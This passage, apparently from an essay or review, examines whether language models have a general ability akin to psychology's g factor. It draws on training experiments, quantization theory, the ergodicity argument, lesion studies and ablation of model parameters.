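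However, they kept the training text, tokenizer and basic network design fixed. Models trained on the same mixture of text that reach the same average loss have probably learned much the same things, but a model trained on a different mixture could reach that loss with different skills.

Changing the training text can improve one skill without improving the rest. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) retrained the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2 on 210 billion tokens with ten small modifications to the training. One replaced 0.09% of the text with artificial mathematics problems. The retrained model became much better at such problems, including some that needed more steps than any it had practised. But its loss curve was almost indistinguishable from the original model's, and it scored 55.2% on 10,000 questions unrelated to the modifications, compared with 55.5% for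 the original.

So the overall loss doesn't determine every score. The result also fits poorly with the idea of a general ability that any useful training raises, although 0.09% of the text may have been too little to raise it noticeably.

The same researchers took a checkpoint of the original model and briefly trained it on the answers to one benchmark at a time. Training on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points, and many other pairs of benchmarks also showed gains. Training on one ordinary benchmark can therefore improve scores on others, perhaps because the benchmarks share content and a format. The ten modifications, by contrast, had no detectable effect on one another's results.

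Yagoubi, Dahou and colleagues (2025), in *NeurIPS 2025 E2LM Competition*, tested a larger difference in training text. They trained one small model on ordinary web pages and another on a mixture of educational pages, code and mathematics. The two scored about equally on HellaSwag throughout training, but the second scored much higher on a reworded version of MMLU.

The rewording removed the multiple-choice format. On standard MMLU, scores for small models were mostly noise over the first 200 billion tokens, while scores on the reworded version improved steadily. Part of the flat stretch that Du and colleagues saw may therefore come from the format rather than a lack of knowledge. The format can't be the whole explanation, because scores on RACE, a multiple-choice reading test with a similar prompt, improved from the start.

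Programming scores have a similar problem. *No Second Run* tested one model's checkpoints on HumanEval in several ways, such as with and without worked examples, and found that the highest-scoring method changed during training. A rise in the score may therefore partly reflect the model getting better at handling the prompt.

### Many small skills learned in order of usefulness

Scores can rise smoothly and together even if a model learns nothing but separate skills. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that predicting text requires a long list of distinct skills and facts, which they call quanta. A model either has a given quantum or doesn't. It learns the most frequently useful ones first, and the usefulness of the k-th quantum follows a power law:

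p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

Here p_k is the chance that a randomly chosen prediction depends on quantum k, ∝ means "is proportional to", and α sets how quickly p_k falls as k increases. If α is 1, predictions depend on the second quantum a quarter as often as on the first, and on the third a ninth as often.

Suppose that each quantum lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it applies. Once the model has learned the first n quanta, the loss that it could still remove is the sum of p_k over all the later ones, which is approximately proportional to n^−α. To connect this with training time, Michaud and colleagues assume that a quantum that comes up half as often takes twice as many steps to learn. After S steps the model then has

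n ∝ S^(1/(α+1))

quanta. With α equal to 1, training for 100 times as long gives it 10 times as many quanta and cuts the remaining loss to a tenth. The loss falls smoothly because each step down is tiny compared with the total.

They demonstrated this by training a small network on an artificial problem made of 500 subtasks. Each subtask was to work out whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones had an odd or even sum. Some subtasks appeared far more often than others, following the power law. The network learned individual subtasks abruptly, roughly from most to least frequent, while its average loss fell smoothly.

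Suppose a mathematics test draws on the 500 odd-numbered quanta among the first 1,000, and a history test draws on the 500 even-numbered ones. A model that has learned the first 200 quanta scores 20% on both tests, and one that has learned the first 600 scores 60% on both. The two scores are almost perfectly correlated, although the tests share no skills and learning one subject doesn't help with the other.

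By the same reasoning, if more compute takes a model further down the list, models trained with more compute will do better on both tests. A model's place on the list, n, would then predict all its scores, and factor analysis would find a single factor. But n is only a count of what the model has learned, and extra training in mathematics wouldn't improve its history scores. The theory also explains why models with the same loss had the same scores in Du and colleagues' experiment, because they would have learned the same quanta. Training on a different mixture of text would reorder the list, as the small models' results on HellaSwag and MMLU suggest.

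Evidence that real language models learn this way is limited. Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 predictions by a small Pythia model according to which of its parameters mattered for them. Many groups corresponded to a recognisable skill, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. Group sizes declined with a slope of about −1.24, while the theory implied −1.08, a difference within the method's uncertainty of at least 0.2. Most predictions improved at several model sizes, so each would have to depend on many quanta. The researchers say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

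Later work supports part of the theory. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) broke down the loss by example and by direction of change in the network's parameters, and found groups of examples whose loss fell suddenly with no unusual change in the average loss.

Usefulness may not be the only thing that determines the order in which skills are learned. In its review of the research, *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) describes two other possibilities: skills may be learned one after another, like falling dominoes, or broad training may supply what a narrower skill needs. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) develops the domino version, which keeps the discrete skills but changes when they are learned, and so predicts a different rate of improvement. Where one skill is needed for another, the theory is closer to mutualism, although the first skill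 may help the second without being helped in return.

### The order in which skills appear

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), Liu, Sun and colleagues tested whether different models learn skills in the same order. They used ten models from the Pythia, OLMo-2, OLMo-3 and LLM360 families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They ran about 20 checkpoints of each model on 91 simple tasks, such as copying a string, translating a word, naming a capital and doing two-step arithmetic. They counted a skill as learned when accuracy first passed 80%.

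The order was very similar from model to model, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. Copying came first, followed by simple operations on letters and finding facts in a passage, and multi-step arithmetic came late. When a skill instead counted as learned once a model reached 50% or 80% of its own best score, the average correlation fell to between 0.50 and 0.53, and for some pairs of models it was below 0.1. Liu and colleagues point out that a weak model can reach half of its own best score while still being poor at a task. But their fixed threshold put all the tasks a model never learned into one final group, so models that failed the same hard tasks appeared to learn them at the same point.

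Neither version of the result is enough to tell which explanation is right. If one general ability grew during training and tasks differed only in difficulty, every model would pass the easy ones first. If models instead learned separate quanta in order of usefulness, the order would also be consistent, at least for models trained on similar text.

Some of the tasks combined two simpler ones. Turning "run" into "RUNNING", for example, requires finding the "-ing" form and writing it in capitals. In 54 of 76 cases, the model learned the combined task no earlier than its parts. It learned the combination before one of the parts in 19 cases and before both in three. A combined task is usually harder anyway, so the most common order doesn't show that the parts helped the model learn it.

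Liu and colleagues also used the curves of tasks that the network represents in a similar way to predict how accuracy on a combined task would develop. The average R² was between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model. This measure is the squared correlation between two mostly rising curves, so it has the problem described earlier. For the largest model, leaving the other combined tasks out of the calculation raised R² from 0.84 to 0.86 but also raised the average error from 10 to 24 percentage points.

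Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, asked whether a model that learns a fact can use it in every format at once. At each of 105 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, 102 of them from before post-training, they tested 230 facts, such as the capital of France. They used six formats, including open questions, fill-in-the-blank and multiple choice. They expected a model that knew a fact in one format to know it in any other format it could already handle.

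In 47.9% of the 1,031 testable cases, it wasn't. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the figure was 50.3%. These figures depend partly on a lenient rule that counted a model as able to "handle" a format if it got at least a quarter of the facts right in it.

Some formats are also easier than others. Facts the model could recall in its own words often became available in other formats on time, while facts it could only pick from a list often didn't. Difficulty is only part of the explanation, because 23% of the variation in how strongly the final model favoured the right answer came from particular combinations of fact and format.

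This counts against the idea that a model acquires a piece of knowledge once and then does better on every test that needs it. If sampling theory is right, the elements it proposes may have to be narrower than facts. Elhelo and colleagues followed individual facts, so their result doesn't rule out a general ability. Average scores over hundreds of facts could still rise together.

### Copies trained from different random starts

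The cleanest comparison is between copies of one model that differ only by chance. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 training runs to the original Pythia models, making ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The runs at each size differ only in their initial parameter values and in how the training text is shuffled and packed together.

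The 50 training runs went much the same way. Scores improved most after step 1,000, although at every size except the largest they fell at some point between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Only two runs, both of the largest size, had final scores far from the average for their size, and they were the only two with sudden spikes in the loss. Instability of this kind could lower many scores at once and so make tests correlate, without anything we would normally call a general ability.

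The copies had similar scores but differed in which questions they got right. By the end of training, their answers to individual multiple-choice questions agreed at only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

A single skill can also appear at very different times. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded when each model in the same 50 runs could first continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The skill appeared abruptly, at different steps in different copies. Larger models learned it earlier on average, and all copies of the two largest sizes acquired it, but some of the smaller models never did. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found a similar split in models trained to add numbers. At many sizes, the copies fell into two groups, only one of which could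 handle longer numbers than it had practised.

These chance differences in timing would make a good test of the explanations. For each run, a researcher could record when the model first managed each of two unrelated tasks, subtract the average time for models of that size, and correlate the results across runs. If the skills had a common cause, runs that were early on one task would tend to be early on the other, whereas if the skills were separate, the times would be unrelated.

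No one appears to have published this analysis, although the checkpoints are public. Baherwani and colleagues studied four tasks, including completing a pattern and working out which of two people a sentence refers to, but they report their main results for each task separately. Some of these tasks may depend on the same ability to copy from earlier text, which could explain a correlation between them.

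Ten runs of one size would be too few, since even a correlation of 0.6 could easily arise by chance. With all 50 runs, a correlation above about 0.3 would be unlikely to arise by chance. The models are very small and do no better than guessing on several standard tests, including ARC-Challenge and WinoGrande, so the analysis could cover only simple skills. Van der Wal and colleagues mention another team's ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, which would allow harder tests, but that team has not released its checkpoints.

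### Skills that fall during post-training

Post-training could be more revealing, because it often improves some skills at the expense of others. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on instruction following, its instruction-following score rose while its score on graduate-level science fell. They compared scores only from before and after fine-tuning, so their results can't show whether the two scores moved at the same time or whether one fell first and recovered.

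A series of checkpoints could show this. The instruction-tuned version of OLMo-2-7B has seven public checkpoints, including the final model, and *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used all of them to study how models acquire language. No published study appears to have measured mathematics, science knowledge and instruction following across such a series and correlated the changes. Seven checkpoints give only six changes, which is enough to reveal a large trade-off but too few to measure a correlation precisely.

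## What correlations between models say about the inside of one model

A correlation between models describes how they differ from one another, so it doesn't establish that two abilities are connected inside each model. Even if models that are good at mathematics also tend to be good at programming, the two abilities may be related in the opposite way inside each one.

Suppose three models have training budgets of 10, 20 and 40 units. Each unit goes to either mathematics or code and raises the score in that subject by one point.

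| Model | Budget | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| C | 40 | 20 | 20 |

Across the three models, the scores correlate at 0.92. But each model's budget is fixed, so every unit a developer moves to mathematics is taken from code. If B's developer tried many ways of splitting its 20 units, the two scores would correlate at −1.

Let T be a model's total budget and d half the difference between its two scores. Its mathematics score is then T/2 + d and its code score is T/2 − d, which gives

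covariance of the scores = variance of T/2 − variance of d

For the three models, this is 38.9 − 1.6, or 37.3. The positive term is much larger than the negative one because the budgets differ so much. Inside a single model, T doesn't vary, so only the negative term is left.

The within-model correlation also depends on what changes inside the model. If A's developer kept to a 60:40 split as it used its 10 units, both scores would rise throughout training and correlate at +1 across A's checkpoints. A model therefore has one within-model correlation for further training, another for shifting effort between subjects, and others for different kinds of damage.

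### Ergodicity

Psychologists ran into the same problem with people. *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* (Borsboom and Haslbeck, 2024) gives the example of typing. People who type faster usually make fewer mistakes, because good typists are both quick and accurate. But someone who has to type faster than usual makes more mistakes.

The two kinds of pattern are certain to match if a process is ergodic, a term from thermodynamics that the psychologist Peter Molenaar brought into psychology in 2004. In an ergodic process, measuring many individuals once gives the same averages, variances and correlations as measuring one individual many times. Molenaar (2015), in *On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches*, gives two conditions for normally distributed scores:

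- The process is stationary, which means that an individual's average and the relationships between their scores stay the same over time.
- The process is homogeneous, which means that the same statistical model, with the same numbers in it, describes every individual.

A standard result about covariance shows why both conditions matter. For individuals measured at one moment,

covariance between individuals = covariance of their own averages + average covariance within individuals

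If everyone has the same average, the first term on the right is zero. If everyone also has the same covariance, the second term equals that covariance, and so does the overall covariance. Hamaker and Schuurman (2025), in *Ergodicity in psychology*, imagine a study in which a drink makes every person less anxious by the same amount, yet people who drink more are more anxious on average. The covariance within each person is negative, but the differences between people's averages are large enough to make the overall covariance positive.

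Molenaar points out that learning breaks the first condition because the learner's average keeps changing. Language models in training therefore aren't ergodic. A model may be stationary once training ends, but then its scores change only through luck and the way testers run the tests, which leaves little for a factor to explain. Models also have very different average scores, which breaks the second condition.

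Molenaar concludes that without ergodicity there is no lawful relation between the pattern across individuals and the pattern within one. This is strongly worded, since the two may still resemble each other, but nobody can assume they do without studying individuals separately. In simulations by Molenaar and colleagues, some individuals followed a one-factor model, others a two-factor model and so on. A model with only one or two factors fitted the differences between individuals extremely well, even when most individuals had some other structure.

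### What "if Einstein had been less intelligent" means

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden apply this to general intelligence (g) in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003). They accept that differences in g may cause differences in test scores between people, but they deny that a factor analysis of those differences can show that g does anything inside one person.

Borsboom and colleagues discuss the claim that Einstein would have scored lower on an IQ test if he had been less intelligent. They think it compares him with somebody else, though it seems to describe something in his head, because the data can show only that a less intelligent person drawn from the population would have scored lower. They contrast this with height. Einstein could reach a higher shelf by putting on platform shoes, and a taller person could reach it in ordinary shoes. We know that making one person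 taller has the same effect as choosing a taller person, but for intelligence someone would have to show this.

They also follow Einstein through a single test question asking for the next number after 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads it, holds the numbers in mind, tries out some rules, remembers how to add and writes down 13. This account includes perception, working memory and long-term memory, but not g as a further step. Defenders of g could answer that it is a property of those steps, such as how quickly or reliably they work. That may be true, but it is a claim about how Einstein thinks, which factor analysis of many people's scores doesn't test.

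Borsboom and colleagues distinguish three kinds of factor, which carry over to AI models quite naturally.

| Kind of factor | How it relates to individuals | What it would mean for AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Locally homogeneous | The same factor explains differences between individuals and changes within each one | Whatever raises a model's general ability raises its scores in the same proportions that separate strong models from weak ones |
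| Locally heterogeneous | Individuals have different structures | Training in mathematics helps with code in one model family but not in another |
| Locally irrelevant | The factor explains differences between individuals but no changes within them | General ability ranks finished models but plays no part in how any of them works |

The evidence from AI models so far is against the first row, since Jin and colleagues found different components among the descendants of different base models. Their analysis still compares models with each other, although the comparison is much narrower than usual.

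### Must a cause between individuals also work within them?

The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected that the position of Borsboom and colleagues is unstable. In Judea Pearl's theory of causation, the most widely used modern one, a cause in a population must also be a cause in some part of that population. Weinberger applied this to individuals, arguing that if differences in g cause differences in test scores, then at least one person's scores would change if their g changed.

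Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, replies that a person's g score is only a position relative to other people. A score of 1 means that about 84% of the population scores lower. John's score could fall from 1 to 0 because he changed, or because everyone else improved while he stayed the same. Similarly, Vincenzo Nibali could have lost the 2014 Tour de France by riding more slowly or because another cyclist rode faster.

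An AI model's relative position often falls even though its answers stay the same. A model that is one standard deviation above average when it comes out may be only average a year later, because developers have released better ones.

The reply shows that a causal reading confined to the population is possible. Borsboom doesn't find that reading attractive, and grants that much of what psychologists do, including the search for genes for intelligence, makes little sense under it. The reading also fits poorly with claims about language models. Someone who claims that language models have a general ability usually means that each model contains something that would raise all its scores if a developer improved it. Weinberger is right that this claim is about individuals, and it needs evidence from individuals.

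### What differences between models can still suggest

Patterns between individuals can be good evidence about what happens inside them. Borsboom and Haslbeck point out that researchers learned smoking causes cancer largely by comparing smokers with non-smokers. They suggest writing a theory as equations or a simulation, deriving its predictions both between and within individuals, and checking both.

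Suppose every model has a shared mechanism of quality q, which contributes l_i q to its score on test i. This would produce a positive manifold across models, but so would differences in their budgets without any shared mechanism.

The theory also predicts that if damage to one model lowers its q by δ, its score on each test should fall by l_i δ. The score on a test with a loading of 0.8 would fall twice as much as the score on a test with a loading of 0.4. Damage to a part that serves only one test should not change the other scores. The budget theory predicts no general pattern of this kind, because mathematics and code could use entirely separate parts.

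### Brain damage and general intelligence

Strokes, tumours and injuries have long provided a rough version of this experiment in people. In *Testing the structure of human cognitive ability*, Protzko and Colom (2021) use such cases to choose between theories that fit ordinary test scores equally well. They find that damage to a small area of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, causes local deficits rather than a decline across all abilities. A theory must therefore allow one ability to decline while others that normally correlate with it do not.

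The bifactor model and Thomson's model of many small bonds do best by this standard. In the bifactor model, which Ilić and Gignac used for language models, damage can lower a narrower factor and leave the general one intact.

The verdict on Thomson holds only if the bonds form clusters, as he sometimes allowed, and the bonds in a cluster lie close together in the brain. If ten tests each used a random 47.5% of the bonds instead, the correlations between them would be typical of human tests, and only 0.525^9, or 0.3%, of one test's bonds would be used by none of the other nine. Almost any damage would therefore lower several scores.

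Injuries that seem to impair only one ability are harder to explain under mutualism, though perhaps not as hard as it first appears. In the example of 16 abilities that help one another with a strength of 0.05, the equilibrium formula implies that a lesion lowering one ability's limit by 10 points would eventually lower that ability by 11.4 points and each of the others by 1.9. A study of patients with varied injuries could easily miss a loss of 1.9 points. Abilities might also help one another only while they are growing, in which case damage in adulthood wouldn't spread.

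Other lesion studies suggest that some parts of the brain do serve many tasks. In 2010, Woolgar, Parr and colleagues examined fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, in 80 patients. Only damage to particular frontal and parietal regions predicted a loss of this ability. These regions belong to the multiple-demand system, which becomes active during many kinds of difficult task.

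The brain regions that handle language lie right beside the multiple-demand system. To separate the two, Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues went back to the same patients in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*. They mapped the multiple-demand system from brain scans of 63 healthy people doing a memory task, and the language system from scans of 220 people reading sentences or strings of made-up words. They then calculated how much of each patient's damage fell within each system.

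| Damage to | Correlation with change in fluid intelligence | Correlation with verbal fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-demand system | −0.30 | 0.17 (not significant) |
| Language system | 0.04 | −0.28 |

A negative correlation means that patients with more damage tended to perform worse. In the verbal fluency test, patients named as many words as they could that began with a given letter. Neuroscientists call a pattern like this a double dissociation because each kind of damage is linked to a loss that the other is not. It is much better evidence for separate systems than a loss on one test alone, which could occur because that test is more sensitive to damage.

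The effects are modest. A correlation of −0.30 accounts for 9% of the variance. Some details of the study also favour this result. It left out patients with obvious aphasia, a severe language impairment, so it can't show what extensive language damage does to reasoning. The researchers also removed the part of verbal fluency that fluid intelligence predicts, which makes a link with the multiple-demand system less likely to appear. Nobody had tested the patients before their injuries, so Woolgar and colleagues estimated their earlier fluid intelligence from age and a reading test, using a formula fitted to 33 healthy people.

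*Cognition disconnected* (Sozer, Griffis and colleagues, 2026) looks at g itself, using data from 473 patients who each took up to 23 tests. The study mapped the damage associated with poor language, memory, processing speed and spatial ability, first in the ordinary way and then with g removed from each ability. The maps overlapped less after g was removed. Some reduction is to be expected, because the second method defines the abilities as uncorrelated with one another.

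Low g was itself associated with damage around the junction of the left temporal, parietal and occipital lobes, and with broken connections across the left hemisphere. This pattern differs from the multiple-demand system. The choice of tests may explain part of the difference. Sozer and colleagues estimated g from tests that included naming objects, repeating sentences and following spoken commands, while Woolgar and colleagues used puzzles made of shapes and letters.

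Some brain regions matter for many difficult tasks and others for only a few, so these studies fit neither a brain with one all-purpose part nor a brain of separate parts. Most of the evidence still comes from comparing patients with one another.

### Disabling parts of a language model

Researchers can test the same language model before and after damaging it, choose exactly what to disable, and start again with a fresh copy, all of which is almost impossible with patients. Disabling enough of any network will lower every score, so researchers still need to compare the result with the effects of damage of the same size in random places and damage aimed at a different ability.

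The invented results below show how many points a model loses on three tests.

| What the researcher disables | Mathematics | Code | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen numbers | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Numbers most important for mathematics | 30 | 18 | 3 |
| Numbers most important for history | 4 | 3 | 25 |

Mathematics and history form a double dissociation here, so they rely largely on different parts of the network. With the second row alone, we couldn't tell whether history used different parts or was just harder to disrupt. Code relies on some of the same parts as mathematics. If the second and third rows had both shown losses of about 25 on every test, that would suggest that all three abilities need a common part.

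The results of Kim and colleagues, described earlier, fall between these cases. Disabling the numbers behind an ability sometimes raised a score, mainly on narrowly defined reasoning tasks. These gains are hard to explain if each set of numbers contains part of one general ability that helps with everything, though small gains could be noise.

Comparing their lists of important numbers could reveal more about what different abilities share. Each list contained about 1% of the numbers in the relevant layers, so two random lists of that size would have only about 1% of their entries in common. If the lists for arithmetic and for recalling facts shared 30%, a researcher could disable the shared numbers in one copy of the model and the rest of the listed numbers in another. If the shared numbers form a common mechanism, disabling them should lower many scores, while disabling the others should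 have narrower effects.

Michaud and colleagues found skill-like groups of predictions, which also suggest that models have specialised parts. This evidence is less direct because they measured which parameters mattered without disabling them.

Even a perfect double dissociation would be compatible with the positive manifold. In the budget example, mathematics and code could occupy entirely separate parts of each network and still correlate at 0.92 across models. Finding that separation would be evidence against a shared mechanism as the cause of the correlation, but compute, data and developers' choices would remain possible causes.

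A general ability could also be a property of the whole network, as Ilić and Gignac's suggestion of a common efficiency in processing information might be. Disabling one small part at a time would then never isolate it. A researcher might get closer by disabling more and more of the network's numbers, chosen at random, and recording how fast each test score falls. If scores fell in proportion to the tests' loadings found between models, that would be some evidence that the same dimension applies within and between models. However, a hard test might lose points first just because it is hard.

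### A part that every task needs

If an experiment found that removing one part of the network ruined every score, that part might be a general ability, but it might equally be the part that processes the question. Disconnecting a computer's power supply also stops every program, although the power supply does none of the computing.

The difference shows up when the part gets better. In a simple model of a test,

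score = chance of understanding the question × chance of solving it once understood

Suppose a model understands 99% of the questions in both mathematics and history. If it can solve 80% of the mathematics questions it understands and 60% of the history questions it understands, it scores 79.2% in mathematics and 59.4% in history. The table shows how these scores change if only the percentage of questions it understands changes.

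| Questions understood | Mathematics | History |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| 99% | 79.2% | 59.4% |
| 100% | 80.0% | 60.0% |

Damaging basic language processing halves both scores, while perfecting it adds less than one point to either. An experiment that only disables abilities would therefore make language processing look like the model's most important ability, even though improving it would barely help developers build a better model.

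Like the ability to follow instructions, such a part would make scores correlate only if models differed in it. Conversely, a modest difference in how well models keep track of a long argument might produce much of the correlation, even though disabling that skill would not affect performance on easy questions.

So the damage experiment alone would not show that a shared part supports a general ability of the kind Spearman had in mind. Models would also have to differ in that part, and improving it in one model would have to raise scores on tests that otherwise have little in common. Improving a part is harder than damaging it because it usually takes further training, which may change other things too.

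### Models with equal scores can learn differently

Two models with the same scores may still respond differently to the same training. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Target-Independent Micro-Interventions for Predicting Training Response Across Language-Model Families*, tried to measure this difference with four very short training episodes.

A simple proof shows that current scores aren't always enough to predict how a model will respond to training. Suppose two models have identical scores, and a course of mathematics training would raise the first model's score by 4 points and the second's by none. Any method that uses only current scores has to make the same prediction for both. If it predicts a gain of 2 points, it is wrong by 2 points each time, and any other prediction is further off for one of the models. In general, the larger of the two errors is at least half the difference between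 the responses. Whether current scores fall short in practice depends on how differently models with similar scores respond to training.

Liu and colleagues used five models with between 7 and 9 billion parameters, each from a different family. They trained each model briefly in three runs and saved nine checkpoints per run, which made 135 starting points. They then ran each of the four short episodes from a fresh copy of every checkpoint. The episodes taught artificial tasks, such as rewriting symbols and adding up entries in a table, and each episode used only 32 examples.

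After each episode, the researchers measured how much the model's ability to predict the right text had changed in five areas: mathematics, code, science, reading and Wikipedia articles. Four episodes and five areas give 20 numbers per checkpoint, which describe how that checkpoint responds to training. They then tested whether these numbers could predict the effects of a different course of training, on 32 real examples of mathematics, code, science or reading questions.

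One of their methods treats the new training as a mixture of the four short episodes:

predicted change = a_1 R_1 + a_2 R_2 + a_3 R_3 + a_4 R_4

Each R lists the five changes that one episode caused in this checkpoint. The weights a_1 to a_4 are specific to the new training and come from other model families. If mathematics training had weights of 0.5 for the first two episodes and zero for the others, the method would predict the average of the first two episodes' effects. A second, more flexible method can use all 20 numbers to predict each change.

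The table compares both methods with predictions from the five current scores alone. Errors are in standard deviations of the changes seen in the families used to fit the predictions.

| Family tested | Current scores only | Mixture method | Flexible method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Mistral and OLMo, each predicted from the other two | 9.99 | 7.78 | 7.77 |
| GLM-4 | 1.34 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Granite | 1.17 | 0.63 | 0.54 |

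For the first three families, the short episodes reduced the average squared error by 39.4%, but the remaining error of nearly eight standard deviations is still very large. The results for GLM-4 and Granite are better evidence. Liu and colleagues fixed those predictions before running the training they predicted, and the squared error fell by 71% to 78%.

The methods were less consistent at predicting whether a score would go up or down. On GLM-4, the mixture method reached a balanced accuracy of 0.75, compared with 0.37 for current scores and 0.50 for guessing. On Granite, the mixture method and current scores were nearly equal, at 0.657 and 0.654.

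These results suggest that the short episodes provide information about a model that its scores don't. They don't quite establish this, because the main comparisons are between prediction methods, not between models with equal scores. Current scores may have predicted badly partly because a rule fitted to some model families extrapolates poorly to a family with a different range of scores. The episodes may also have an advantage because they measure changes, which is what the researchers wanted to predict.

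For choosing what to train on next, averaging how other families had responded at the same point in their runs was cruder than combining current scores with short episodes, but at least as good. Liu and colleagues measured how much worse each method's choice among the four courses of training was than the best available one, so lower is better. Averaging got 0.410 on GLM-4 and 0.212 on Granite, while the combination got 0.434 and 0.217.

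The failures bear more directly on whether all models share one structure. On GLM-4, the mixture method got the direction wrong for every clear-cut change that science training produced. Liu and colleagues repeated the science training four more times from each checkpoint, and the changes went the same way as before, so chance doesn't explain the error. They later compared all five families and, for code, science and reading, rejected the hypothesis that the same weights apply to every family. The result for mathematics was unclear.

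This looks like a failure of Molenaar's second condition, homogeneity. The same 32 science examples act like one mixture of simple lessons in some families and a different mixture in GLM-4. A developer can still rank all five families on a single factor, but couldn't use it to predict what science training will do to the next model.

A researcher could use the 135 checkpoints for a more direct test by pairing checkpoints from different families whose five current scores are nearly equal and giving both the same training. If the resulting changes differed more within pairs than between repeated runs of a single checkpoint, that would show that models with equal scores can differ in how they learn.
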